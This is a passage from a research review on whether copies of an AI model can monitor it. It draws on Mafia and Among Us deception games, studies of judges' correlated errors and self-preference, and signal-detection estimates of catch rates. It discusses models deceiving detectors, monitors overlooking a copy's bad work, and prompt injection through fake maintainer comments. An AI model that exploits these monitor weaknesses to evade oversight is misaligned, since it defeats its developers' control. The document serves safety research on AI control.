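DeepSeek's row looks like a bias towards copies, since the town did 14 points worse when the liar was a copy of the villager. GPT-5 Mini's row points slightly the other way. But both rows also fit a simpler explanation, that the town finds it harder to win when DeepSeek lies and GPT-5 Mini is the detective than when they swap roles. Both villagers did worse in that case, with 60 wins against 65 for GPT-5 Mini and 69 against 83 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek is also the more responsive villager, so the difference should be larger for it even if neither model favours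 copies. Changing which speaker is the copy also changes which model lies and which tells the truth, and two rows aren't enough to separate these effects.

Combining the rows helps a little. Each case appears once with a truthful copy and once with a lying copy, so adding the two differences roughly cancels out the effect of case difficulty. For this pair of models, the town did 9 points better in total when the copy was truthful, but the standard error was also 9 points.

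Averaging the same calculation over all ten pairs of the five models, the town won about 2.5 points more often when the copy was the detective than when it was the liar, with a standard error of 1.4. This hints at a small bias towards copies, but the result depends on including Mistral 7B, whose villagers respond so weakly to the better case that the difficulty of the cases doesn't cancel out. Without Mistral, the town won 2.3 points less often when the copy was the detective, with a standard error of 1.7.

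The crossed games show no consistent bias in either direction, and any average effect is probably smaller than the effect of speaking order. A mafioso that spoke last won 41.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% overall, and a detective gained 7.1 points by speaking last. A better test would use a third model as the detective throughout, and compare how the villager does against a mafioso that is its own copy and against one that is a different model whose skill at lying is known.

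For a developer, the self-play games may matter more than the crossed ones. When a copy monitors a model, it reads both honest and dishonest work from copies of itself. If it gave all of them the same extra trust, it would raise fewer alarms, but a developer could correct for that by lowering the alarm threshold. It would be much worse if the monitor couldn't tell dishonest copies from honest ones. The villager in Mini-Mafia's self-play games has to make this distinction, and it did about as well as expected from its general skill.

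### Copies against strangers in Among Us

Not all the evidence points to skill. Mirakhor's master's thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), introduces AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us in which players must say at fixed points in each meeting whom they suspect. Its 21 models are newer than those in most of these studies and include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They played more than 8,700 games, about 1,900 of them in self-play.

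Mirakhor compared each model's behaviour against copies of itself with its behaviour against other models. Impostors were worse at deceiving a crew of a different model than a crew of copies. This is the most direct evidence that deception is harder to detect when both sides are the same model.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is the choice of opponents. The 20 models in the games between different models could have formed 380 ordered pairings, but Mirakhor ran 74, with between 5 and 30 games for each in a given set-up. Differences in the models' skill would have averaged out if every model had met every other equally often. If the crews in the selected pairings happened to be better than average at detection, impostors would have struggled more for that reason alone.

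Suspicion of outsiders could also explain the result. In these games, an impostor from a different model is surrounded by crewmates that are all copies of one another. Grok's players in Carrot-Parsnip sometimes voted out an honest outsider under similar conditions. A crew that distrusts an unfamiliar style will be harder to deceive, but it will also accuse more innocent outsiders. A developer switching to a different monitor wouldn't want to reproduce that bias.

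Mirakhor also found that win rates changed only slightly when the impostor and crew were from the same company's model family. Models in a family, such as Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, have different weights, so this doesn't test copies. But it makes it less likely that a shared company style or similar training data has a large effect.

Models may also be somewhat worse at judging how far to suspect their copies. When the crew and the impostor were different models, players' stated suspicions were well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the players given a 30% chance of guilt really were impostors. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was under 2 points for every model, compared with 5 to 11 points in self-play. Mirakhor attributes the increase to smaller samples, since each model made only about 2,500 to 9,000 predictions in self-play. If the predictions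 were independent, samples of that size would normally produce a gap of only 1 to 3 points by chance. Predictions from the same meeting aren't independent, so the true figure for chance is higher, but chance may not explain the whole increase.

The two studies suggest that sameness has at most a modest effect on detection. Mini-Mafia shows little sign of an effect, though a witness usually names the liar in its game. AmongUs-X finds an effect in a setting closer to ordinary hidden-role games, but its comparison is less controlled.

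### Whether models lie better than they detect

If skill explains most of the failures, it matters whether the models are bad at detecting lies or good at telling them. Holding one side fixed can show which. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, the same GPT-4-Turbo reader identified the mafia less often in GPT-4o's games than in games played by humans. Since the reader was the same, the difference must come from the games. GPT-4o may be harder to catch than a typical human player. But the people and the models also write very differently, and the reader may not have been equally good at interpreting both.

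Comparisons between skill at deception and skill at detection can mislead if they measure the two differently. *Confident at the moment of action* summarises WOLF as finding that deception comes more easily than detection, because werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of turns while other players judged only slightly more than half of statements correctly. These figures show how often werewolves lied and how often their listeners were right, but not how often a lie succeeded.

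Golechha and Garriga-Alonso put both skills on a common scale. Besides their games with two models, they ran 2,054 games of Among Us with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, assigning models to the seven seats at random. Each model has a deception Elo from its games as an impostor and a detection Elo from its games as a crewmate. All ratings start at 1500. After each game, an impostor's rating changes according to:

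new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result depends on the gap between the impostor's rating and the crew's average rating. An impostor has an expected result of 0.5 against an equally rated crew, so it gains 16 points if it wins.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had much higher deception ratings than other models, but their detection ratings were similar to those of smaller and older models. Newer models were better at deception but not at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier progress is improving deception more than detection.

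The design may, however, exaggerate the difference. A crewmate is one of five teammates, usually from several different models, who all win or lose together. An impostor is one of only two. One excellent detector therefore influences the outcome less than one excellent liar does, so the detector's rating will stay closer to the average. The deception ratings did spread over roughly twice the range of the detection ratings, as we would expect even if models varied as much in detection as in deception. If detection ratings are compressed, a model that improves equally at both skills will seem to have improved mostly at deception.

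Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found the reverse in Mafia. They study whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, and they use Mafia as a small-scale version of that problem, with five villagers as overseers and one mafioso trying to escape detection. They tested 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, and measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's preferences between models' answers. Skill at detection and skill at deception both rose roughly linearly with general ability, but detection rose faster.

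When both sides are equally capable, the odds depend on the gap between the two lines at that level of ability. The villagers' line is steeper, so the odds shift in their favour as models improve. The baseline for comparison is random elimination, under which the villagers would win about 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of games that open with a night. Villagers who win half their games against an equally capable mafioso are therefore not much better than random voters.

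The two studies may disagree partly because they assign models to roles differently. In the Mafia experiment, one model plays all five villagers, so improving it makes five players better at once, while the lying they face comes from only one model. This would make detection appear to improve faster, and the mixed crews in Among Us would have the opposite effect. The studies also tested different models. None of the 14 in the Mafia experiment was a reasoning model, whereas reasoning models stood out as impostors in Among Us. Detection might have kept pace with deception in earlier models and then fallen behind.

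Results from He and colleagues suggest that some models may be relatively better at deceiving and others at detecting deception. They rated ten models separately on each side of six hidden-role games, and calculated the gap between sides that random play would produce, since a game's rules can favour one side. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to join and sabotage missions, GPT-5 Mini was the best model at playing against the spies, with a rating of 1296, but ranked near the middle as a spy, with 1076. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, also ranked near the middle as a spy, with 1050, but was the worst against them, with 603. A developer would have to compare the two skills in the model it wants to use.

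### Winning without deceiving anyone

All these ratings rest on the assumption that an impostor wins by deceiving people. AmongUs-X was built to check it. Mirakhor measured deception directly, using the suspicions players stated before and after discussion, and compared the result with ratings based on wins.

Across 20 models, crew ratings correlated strongly with how accurately a model identified impostors (+0.81). Impostor ratings correlated only weakly with success at deceiving others (+0.22), and more with how well the impostor survived (+0.47). Calculating the ratings in two other ways gave no stronger correlation with deception.

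An impostor can win by killing at the right moment, staying out of sight or benefiting from other players' mistakes. In self-play, all 21 models scored below zero on the measure of deception, so their talk seems to have made other players more suspicious on the whole. Milkowski and Weninger similarly found that deceptive talk rarely improved an impostor's chances in their own Among Us games.

The correlation of +0.22 is uncertain because it is based on 20 models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to +0.60, so a moderate link remains possible. The models' deception scores were also bunched near zero, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The conversations aren't entirely natural either, because the benchmark scores players' statements for how well they match events in the game and makes players redo those that score badly.

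Even so, the result changes how to read the earlier Among Us ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's "deception Elo" measures how well a model wins as an impostor, and reasoning models may have earned their ratings partly by planning movements and kills better. If agents were getting better at avoiding observation rather than at persuasion, a monitor that reads their work would face a different problem. Fuller records of the agents' actions might help, but more conversation with them wouldn't.

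Mirakhor compared models of different sizes and found that detection improved with size but deception did not. This agrees with the Mafia experiment, even though it comes from a version of the game that had seemed to show the opposite. It is also the better evidence on recent models, but it covers only deception through talk.

Self-play can also create a misleading relationship between the two skills. Among the 21 models in AmongUs-X, those that were better at detecting impostors tended to survive less well as impostors (correlation −0.62). Self-play could produce this correlation even if models don't have to trade one skill for the other, because a good detector's impostors always face good detectors and would survive less often even if they lied as well as any other model's. Llama 3.2 3B was at the other end, with weak detection and high survival. A version of Llama 3.2 also filled every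 seat in Milkowski and Weninger's games, so the impostors there may have succeeded more because the crewmates were poor detectors than because the impostors lied well.

### What a widening gap would mean for a copy

A copy's chances of catching the model it watches depend on the difference between that model's lying and detecting skills. If a model's deception rating were 100 Elo points above its detection rating, a copy would win about 36% of contests against it. If the gap grew to 200 points, this would fall to 24%. The model might have become better at detecting lies in the meantime, but its copies would still catch each other less often. (These are odds of winning a game, and turning them into an alarm rate takes further steps.)

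This doesn't necessarily make a copy a worse choice than a weaker, trusted model, which has to catch the same liar. If the trusted model's detection rating is 100 points below the copy's, it would win 24% of contests against a liar that the copy beats 36% of the time. The copy's advantage depends only on how much better it is at detection, so how fast lying improves doesn't affect which of them has the higher odds.

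The important disagreement between the studies is therefore whether detection improves with ability. If it has stopped improving, as the Among Us ratings suggest, an older trusted model would catch about as much as a copy, and a developer would have little reason to accept the added risk of a misaligned monitor. If detection improves with ability, as the Mafia experiment and AmongUs-X suggest, the copy would catch more. A much weaker overseer could fail often. Engels and colleagues estimate that in Mafia, overseers that start 400 points below the system they oversee would succeed only 13.5% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next.

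A developer that tracked only self-play would miss this distinction. A steady catch rate could mean that detection and deception are improving together or that neither is improving, and the rate could fall even as detection improved. Testing each new model against a fixed set of liars would show whether it is better at detection, and testing it against a fixed set of detectors would show whether it is harder to catch.

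## Shared errors and leniency towards a copy's work

A monitor can approve bad work even when nobody has lied to it. In practice it mostly reads code, plans and reports, and a copy of the model that produced them may miss the same errors. It may also judge work more leniently if it identifies the work as its own. Both failures can happen without the monitor intending to protect the other copy.

Most of the evidence comes from research on judges, models that grade other models' answers. A judge's job is much like a monitor's, except that a judge usually looks for wrong answers rather than misconduct.

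### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are independent. If each is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each is right only half the time, they agree on 50%. A measure of similarity between models therefore has to account for their accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). For multiple-choice questions, it is

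CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability, averaged over all questions, that two models pick the same option when each draws its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Chance agreement is the agreement that two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree.

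Two copies of a model can have a CAPA below 1, depending on how certain the model is of its answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every four-option question and each wrong answer 10%, two copies pick the same option 52% of the time. That is the agreement expected by chance at that accuracy, so their CAPA is 0. If the model is certain of every answer and right on 70% of questions, two copies always agree and their CAPA is 1. Copies share the mistakes that the model is sure of, but a second copy may catch a mistake that came from a guess.

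Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Accurate models tend to resemble the judges more, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

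The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, replacing a copy with another company's model will protect a developer less and less from shared blind spots. However, the study did not establish what causes the trend, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the records a monitor reads.

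Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern by a simpler method. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

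Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had given the same one. The overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked a right answer as wrong if they had got the question wrong themselves.

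No judge in that experiment had any information about who wrote an answer, so favouritism can't explain the result. Marking answers against one's own is enough to produce it. A copy is the extreme case, because it would approve every mistake it would also have made.

### What a second copy adds

A developer might hope to make up for one copy's blind spots by adding another copy as a second monitor. If each monitor misses a share *e* of bad acts, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

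P(both miss) = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

The first term is the chance that both monitors miss if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which is the added chance that both miss because they fail on the same cases.

If each copy misses 35% of bad acts (*e* = 0.35) and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 (*r* = 0.6), both miss 0.1225 + 0.1365, or about 26% of bad acts, compared with 12% if their errors were independent. Adding the second copy therefore reduces misses only from 35% to 26%, because it also misses 74% of the bad acts that the first copy misses.

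The same correlation weakens the opposite strategy of acting only when both monitors raise an alarm. If each copy flags 5% of innocent work and their false alarms are correlated at 0.6, both flag 3.1% of it, compared with 0.25% if their false alarms were independent.

Measured correlations suggest that these inputs are realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other, and treated the majority view of 100 human readers as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each pair from two labelled sets, one general and one about safety. The last two columns below apply the formula to the averages from these experiments.

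| Judges and task | Share each gets wrong | Error correlation | Two judges both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 32% | 0.39 | 19% | 11% |
| Three top models, safety pairs | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 8% |
| Three top models, general pairs | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 0.6% |

Wrong labels may inflate these correlations, because a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly look mistaken on the same case. This matters most for accurate judges. If 4% of the labels were wrong and two judges each made independent errors on 4% of cases, the measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed. However, their models were small and wrong more than a third of the time, so the flipped labels accounted for few of the apparent errors.

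Adding more monitors doesn't help much. Both papers use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from nine independent judges. When the correlation between monitors' errors is *r* = 0.6, no number of monitors is equivalent to more than 1.7 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number of independent judges describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

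The correlations in the table are between different models. Copies of one model might share more errors, and *r* would be 1 if two copies always returned the same verdict. But sampling adds some randomness, and a developer can give the copies different instructions, so their verdicts can differ. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 grading decisions and got the same verdict on 71.

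Different instructions can further reduce the overlap between copies' errors. In their main experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran five small models from different families, each with two styles of prompt, so pairs of judges from the same family were the same model under two prompts. The correlation between these pairs' errors was 0.08 lower than between those of different models on one set of questions, and 0.19 higher on another. The models were right only 63% of the time on the first set, so many of their errors may have been guesses. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling shop products, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. These figures make 0.6 a plausible value for copies, but none of the experiments measured it for copies of a top model looking for misconduct.

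A copy may be better paired with a weaker model than with a second copy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of top models and those of small open ones. Combined with their accuracy figures, this correlation implies that a top model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of the general pairs, compared with about 5.5% for two top models, even though the small model alone is wrong three times as often as the top one. But the top model and the small one would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with 11% for two top models, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

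A judge built on a different design can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, ordinary language models made the same error 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected of independent judges. Human raters had disagreed with one another on many of these cases, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an unclear question.

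### Mistakes and lies

In all these experiments, the models answered the same questions with the same information. If two copies lack the same piece of knowledge, they make the same honest mistake. A copy is poorly suited to catching such mistakes, because it approves the faulty work for the same reason the other copy produced it.

When a copy lies by planting a fault on purpose, its context contains something, such as an instruction or a plan, that marks the work as bad, and the monitor's context does not. The lying copy hasn't made an error that the monitor could share, so an error correlation measured on exam questions is weak evidence of whether the monitor will detect the lie.

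This could be why it seemed to matter so little in Mini-Mafia whether players were copies of the same model, since the mafioso knew that it was guilty. The games involved deliberate lies, whereas the research on judges deals with honest mistakes.

Shared errors can still help a liar. Two copies acting as monitors both lack the liar's information and may accept the same false account, so the two-monitor formula applies to them. Finding a fault is also harder than knowing where one is, and a fault that one copy can't find unaided will usually be hard for the others to find too.

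Some misconduct falls between a mistake and deliberate deception. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they were legitimate. In one of their experiments, Khullar and colleagues led models to write insecure code by adding fake notes from the maintainers as comments in program files. An agent fooled by such a comment hasn't deceived anyone, and a copy that reads the comment while reviewing the code may accept it for the same reason.

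### Whether models recognise their own text

A model could also be lenient because it recognises a text as its own. Researchers disagree about how well models can do this.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 texts that the same models had written. Given a text and a list of all ten, the models named the right author between 10% and 11% of the time, when random guessing would give 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with the companies behind them. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no.

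*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how researchers pose the question. The study tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models were better at recognizing their own text when they had to pick it from two texts shown side by side than when they judged a single text. Grok's suspicion of outsiders in Carrot-Parsnip arose in similar conditions, where it could see several players' styles at once.

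Much of the apparent self-recognition was a judgement of quality, since models tended to claim whichever text they rated as better. They identified their own text almost perfectly when the other author was a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it was a stronger one. In the side-by-side test, the rate at which models picked their own text as theirs rose with the rate at which they picked it as better. One rate explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text.

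Quality doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy at identifying authorship. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do if the other author were equally strong, and most were still above chance. In the test closest to a monitor's task, where the model sees a single text in a user's message, this was true of 19 of 23 set-ups. Accuracy in this format was generally closer to chance, so a monitor that reads one record has less basis for identifying who wrote it than a model that compares two.

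A model's internal activations may also contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three small models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%. It rose to between 66% and 88% when the researchers compared each text's activations with those from labelled examples and used the result to steer the answer. The labelled examples supplied the information about which texts were the model's own, so the experiment shows mainly that activations distinguish between writing styles. It does not show whether an untrained monitor would use that difference.

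### Whether models prefer their own text

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. This included two Qwen models that the panel as a whole ranked last.

A model's preference for its own answers is difficult to measure, because a judge that always picks its own answer over a much weaker model's may simply be accurate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this problem with earlier research.

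Comparing each judge with the other judges, as the medical study did, partly answers the criticism. But a model can prefer its own answers without recognising them. A model that favours brief medical answers will write brief answers and also rank them highly. This would be a shared error like those already described, but about what makes an answer good rather than about a fact. A copy acting as a monitor might accept an omission because it would have left out the same thing.

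In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer to separate preference from quality. When judges weren't told who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own and showed a small bias in the opposite direction. When selections were labelled, judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

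Recognition may still add to the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference was stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own, especially for code. But models tend to claim text they think is good, so the same judgement of quality could explain both the identification and the stronger preference.

Training experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own writing and then used them as judges. After the training that most resembled the judging task, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly ranked its own answers lower. When the researchers trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Training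 a model to treat text as its own can therefore change how it judges, and companies might cause this by accident when they train models on related tasks.

### Reviewing work in the same conversation

Khullar and colleagues studied self-attribution bias by keeping the work fixed and changing only where it appeared. In the baseline, the work is in a user's message in a fresh conversation. They compared this with two kinds of review in the original conversation. In same-turn review, the model does the work and rates it in a single reply. In previous-turn review, the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

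The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code and computer-use tasks. Some code tasks asked for a repair to a real software project, whose own tests showed whether the patch worked. Others contained planted comments, and the researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comments and introduced a security flaw. For computer use, they wrote 200 situations, half involving phishing or scam emails, and also used simulations in which a model can leak confidential documents by email.

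Models rated work more favourably when it appeared as their own. In the clearest measurement, GPT-5 separated its working repair patches from its failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation. This fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 in the same turn. The chance of it rating a random failing patch above a random working one therefore rose from 1% to 8% and 11%.

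Failing patches gained more from the change than working ones did, so a developer couldn't undo the damage just by moving the alarm threshold.

Models also judged their own work more leniently in the other tasks. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch compromised by a prompt injection when they reviewed it as their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer.

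The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches were presented as Claude's own. Results were mixed for essays that the researchers supplied, and seven of the ten models on average rated an essay more harshly when it was presented as theirs. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other authors could therefore miss the bias.

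Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the work did not by itself cause the bias. They put the work in a user's message and varied whether the prompt named the model, another model or nobody as the author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues found that labels alone do shift scores. The tasks may explain the difference, because an insecure patch contains a flaw that the judge can point to, while a label can more easily affect the score on a task with no right answer. A developer can avoid the issue by leaving out the author's name.

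Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it rated risky code. The bias remained, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

### A fresh copy or the same session

These results favour reviewing work with a fresh copy rather than in the session that produced it. In a new context, GPT-5 rated its own patches about as strictly as Claude Sonnet 4 did. The very high AUROC also implies that shared errors had little effect on this task, since a copy that repeated the writer's mistakes would have rated many failing patches highly. However, these results cover only one model and one kind of task, and the exam and judging results give reason to expect more shared errors elsewhere.

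Same-session review is tempting because it takes less computation. The computer can reuse its processing of the conversation so far, whereas a fresh copy has to read the record from the beginning. Khullar and colleagues warn that same-session review probably makes monitoring worse. Their tasks were short, and they had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions unprompted, so the size of the effect in a session lasting hours is unknown.

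A fresh context makes it easier to tell why a model approved its own bad work. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias can look like collusion, even in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. To check for this bias, a developer can repeat the review in a new session that doesn't mention the author. If the monitor now objects, it was probably showing self-attribution bias. If it approves the work again, a different model can check whether the monitor should have been able to find the fault. A fresh context does not remove shared errors, and it would not prevent a copy that recognised another's work from deliberately staying silent.

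## From a vote in a game to an alarm in deployment

A villager in Mini-Mafia knows that one of two players is lying and has to pick which. A monitor usually reads a single session, which is probably innocent, and has to decide whether to raise an alarm. The monitor's task is harder, so a model that votes correctly 92% of the time as a villager would not catch 92% of misconduct as a monitor.

Signal detection theory gives a rough conversion between voting in a game and raising an alarm in deployment. The converted results are illustrations rather than estimates, because votes in a game can't show whether the theory's assumptions hold for a monitor.

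### From a choice to a threshold

Signal detection theory describes how an observer tells two kinds of case apart when the evidence is noisy. Psychologists first applied it to perception, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, jury decisions and medical diagnosis among its other uses. The theory assumes that the observer gives each case a single score, here for how suspicious it looks, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

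Bad cases look more suspicious than innocent ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the gap between the groups' average suspicion scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within one group. At a d′ of 0, the observer can't tell the groups apart. At 2, the average bad case looks more suspicious than about 98% of innocent ones.

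The number of alarms an observer raises also depends on its threshold. In an example from Stanislaw and Todorov, an observer with a d′ of 2 and a low threshold catches 93% of signals but raises a false alarm in 31% of the other cases. A higher threshold would lower both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Likewise, if a monitor raises more alarms after a developer rewrites its instructions, the new instructions may only have lowered its threshold.

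In Mini-Mafia, the villager in effect compares two scores, one for the liar and one for the truthful detective, and votes against the higher. On average, the liar's score is higher by d′. The difference has a standard deviation of √2, because both scores vary. The villager is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This is the equal-variance version of the theory. It assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. By definition, accuracy in this choice is also the AUROC.

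A monitor's catch rate then follows from the share of innocent sessions it may flag:

catch rate = Φ(d′ + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z is the reverse of Φ. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, z is −2.33.

### Two worked cases

In self-play, the town won 65 of 100 games with GPT-5 Mini and 92 with Grok 3 Mini. Suppose these are the villagers' accuracies.

An accuracy of 65% gives a d′ of about 0.55. Keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average innocent session. That threshold is 1.78 standard deviations above the average bad session, so the monitor catches only about 4% of bad sessions. An accuracy of 92% gives a d′ of about 1.99, which puts the same threshold 0.34 standard deviations above the average bad session, and the monitor catches about 37%.

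Suppose, for illustration, that 1 session in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are then bad and 99,900 are innocent. Each monitor would falsely flag 999 sessions, while the first would correctly flag about 4 and the second about 37. The table also includes two looser limits on false alarms.

| False alarms allowed | 65% accuracy: bad acts caught | Genuine flags | 92% accuracy: bad acts caught | Genuine flags |
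|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1 in 270 | 37% | 1 in 28 |
| 2% | 7% | 1 in 305 | 47% | 1 in 43 |
| 5% | 14% | 1 in 370 | 63% | 1 in 80 |

At a 1% limit, the better detector catches almost ten times as many bad acts, although its game score is less than 50% higher. Modest differences between models in a game could therefore matter a great deal in monitoring.

With only 100 games for each model, sampling error alone means the catch rate at a 1% limit could be anywhere from 2% to 8% in the first case and from 19% to 55% in the second.

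The town can also win when the villager votes wrongly. In one game that Costa and Vicente reproduce, the villager voted against the detective, but the mafioso had voted against the villager, which led to a three-way tie, and the random tie-break arrested the mafioso. Such games make villagers look slightly better than they are. But Costa and Vicente ran GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning effort, at least in the roles they held fixed, so its 65 may understate what the model can do.

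In Carrot-Parsnip, when the GPT-4o mini copies eliminated someone, they picked the liar 27.5% of the time. Applying the same reasoning to five suspects gives a d′ of roughly 0.3. A monitor with that d′ would catch about 2% of bad acts at a 1% false-alarm rate. This conversion is rougher because the liar was one of the voters.

The Carrot-Parsnip test that sometimes had no liar needs less conversion, because it gave a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate. For data like these, *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives the standard formula:

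d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The Groks caught a deceptive Haiku in 46% of games and eliminated an honest one in 10%, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.18. With the same d′ and a 1% false-alarm rate, they would catch about 13% of deceptive Haikus. But 50 honest games are too few to measure a rate that low. A developer would need about 300 innocent sessions with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

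### How much depends on equal variance

The assumption that bad and innocent cases vary equally is doubtful. Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that trials with a signal often vary more than trials without one in perception experiments. The same could be true of misconduct, since some bad acts are blatant and others are barely visible.

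*Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives a formula that allows for unequal spreads:

AUROC = Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *σ*²))

Here *μ* is the gap between the two averages and *σ* is the spread of the bad cases, both measured in units of the innocent cases' spread. When *σ* is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

If bad cases vary one and a half times as much as innocent ones, a game accuracy of 65% corresponds to a catch rate of about 14% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an accuracy of 92% corresponds to about 55%. If bad cases vary only three-quarters as much as innocent ones, those catch rates fall to about 0.7% and 22%. The catch rate for the same 65% accuracy can therefore differ twentyfold. Game votes can't narrow this range, because a vote records which player looked worse but not by how much.

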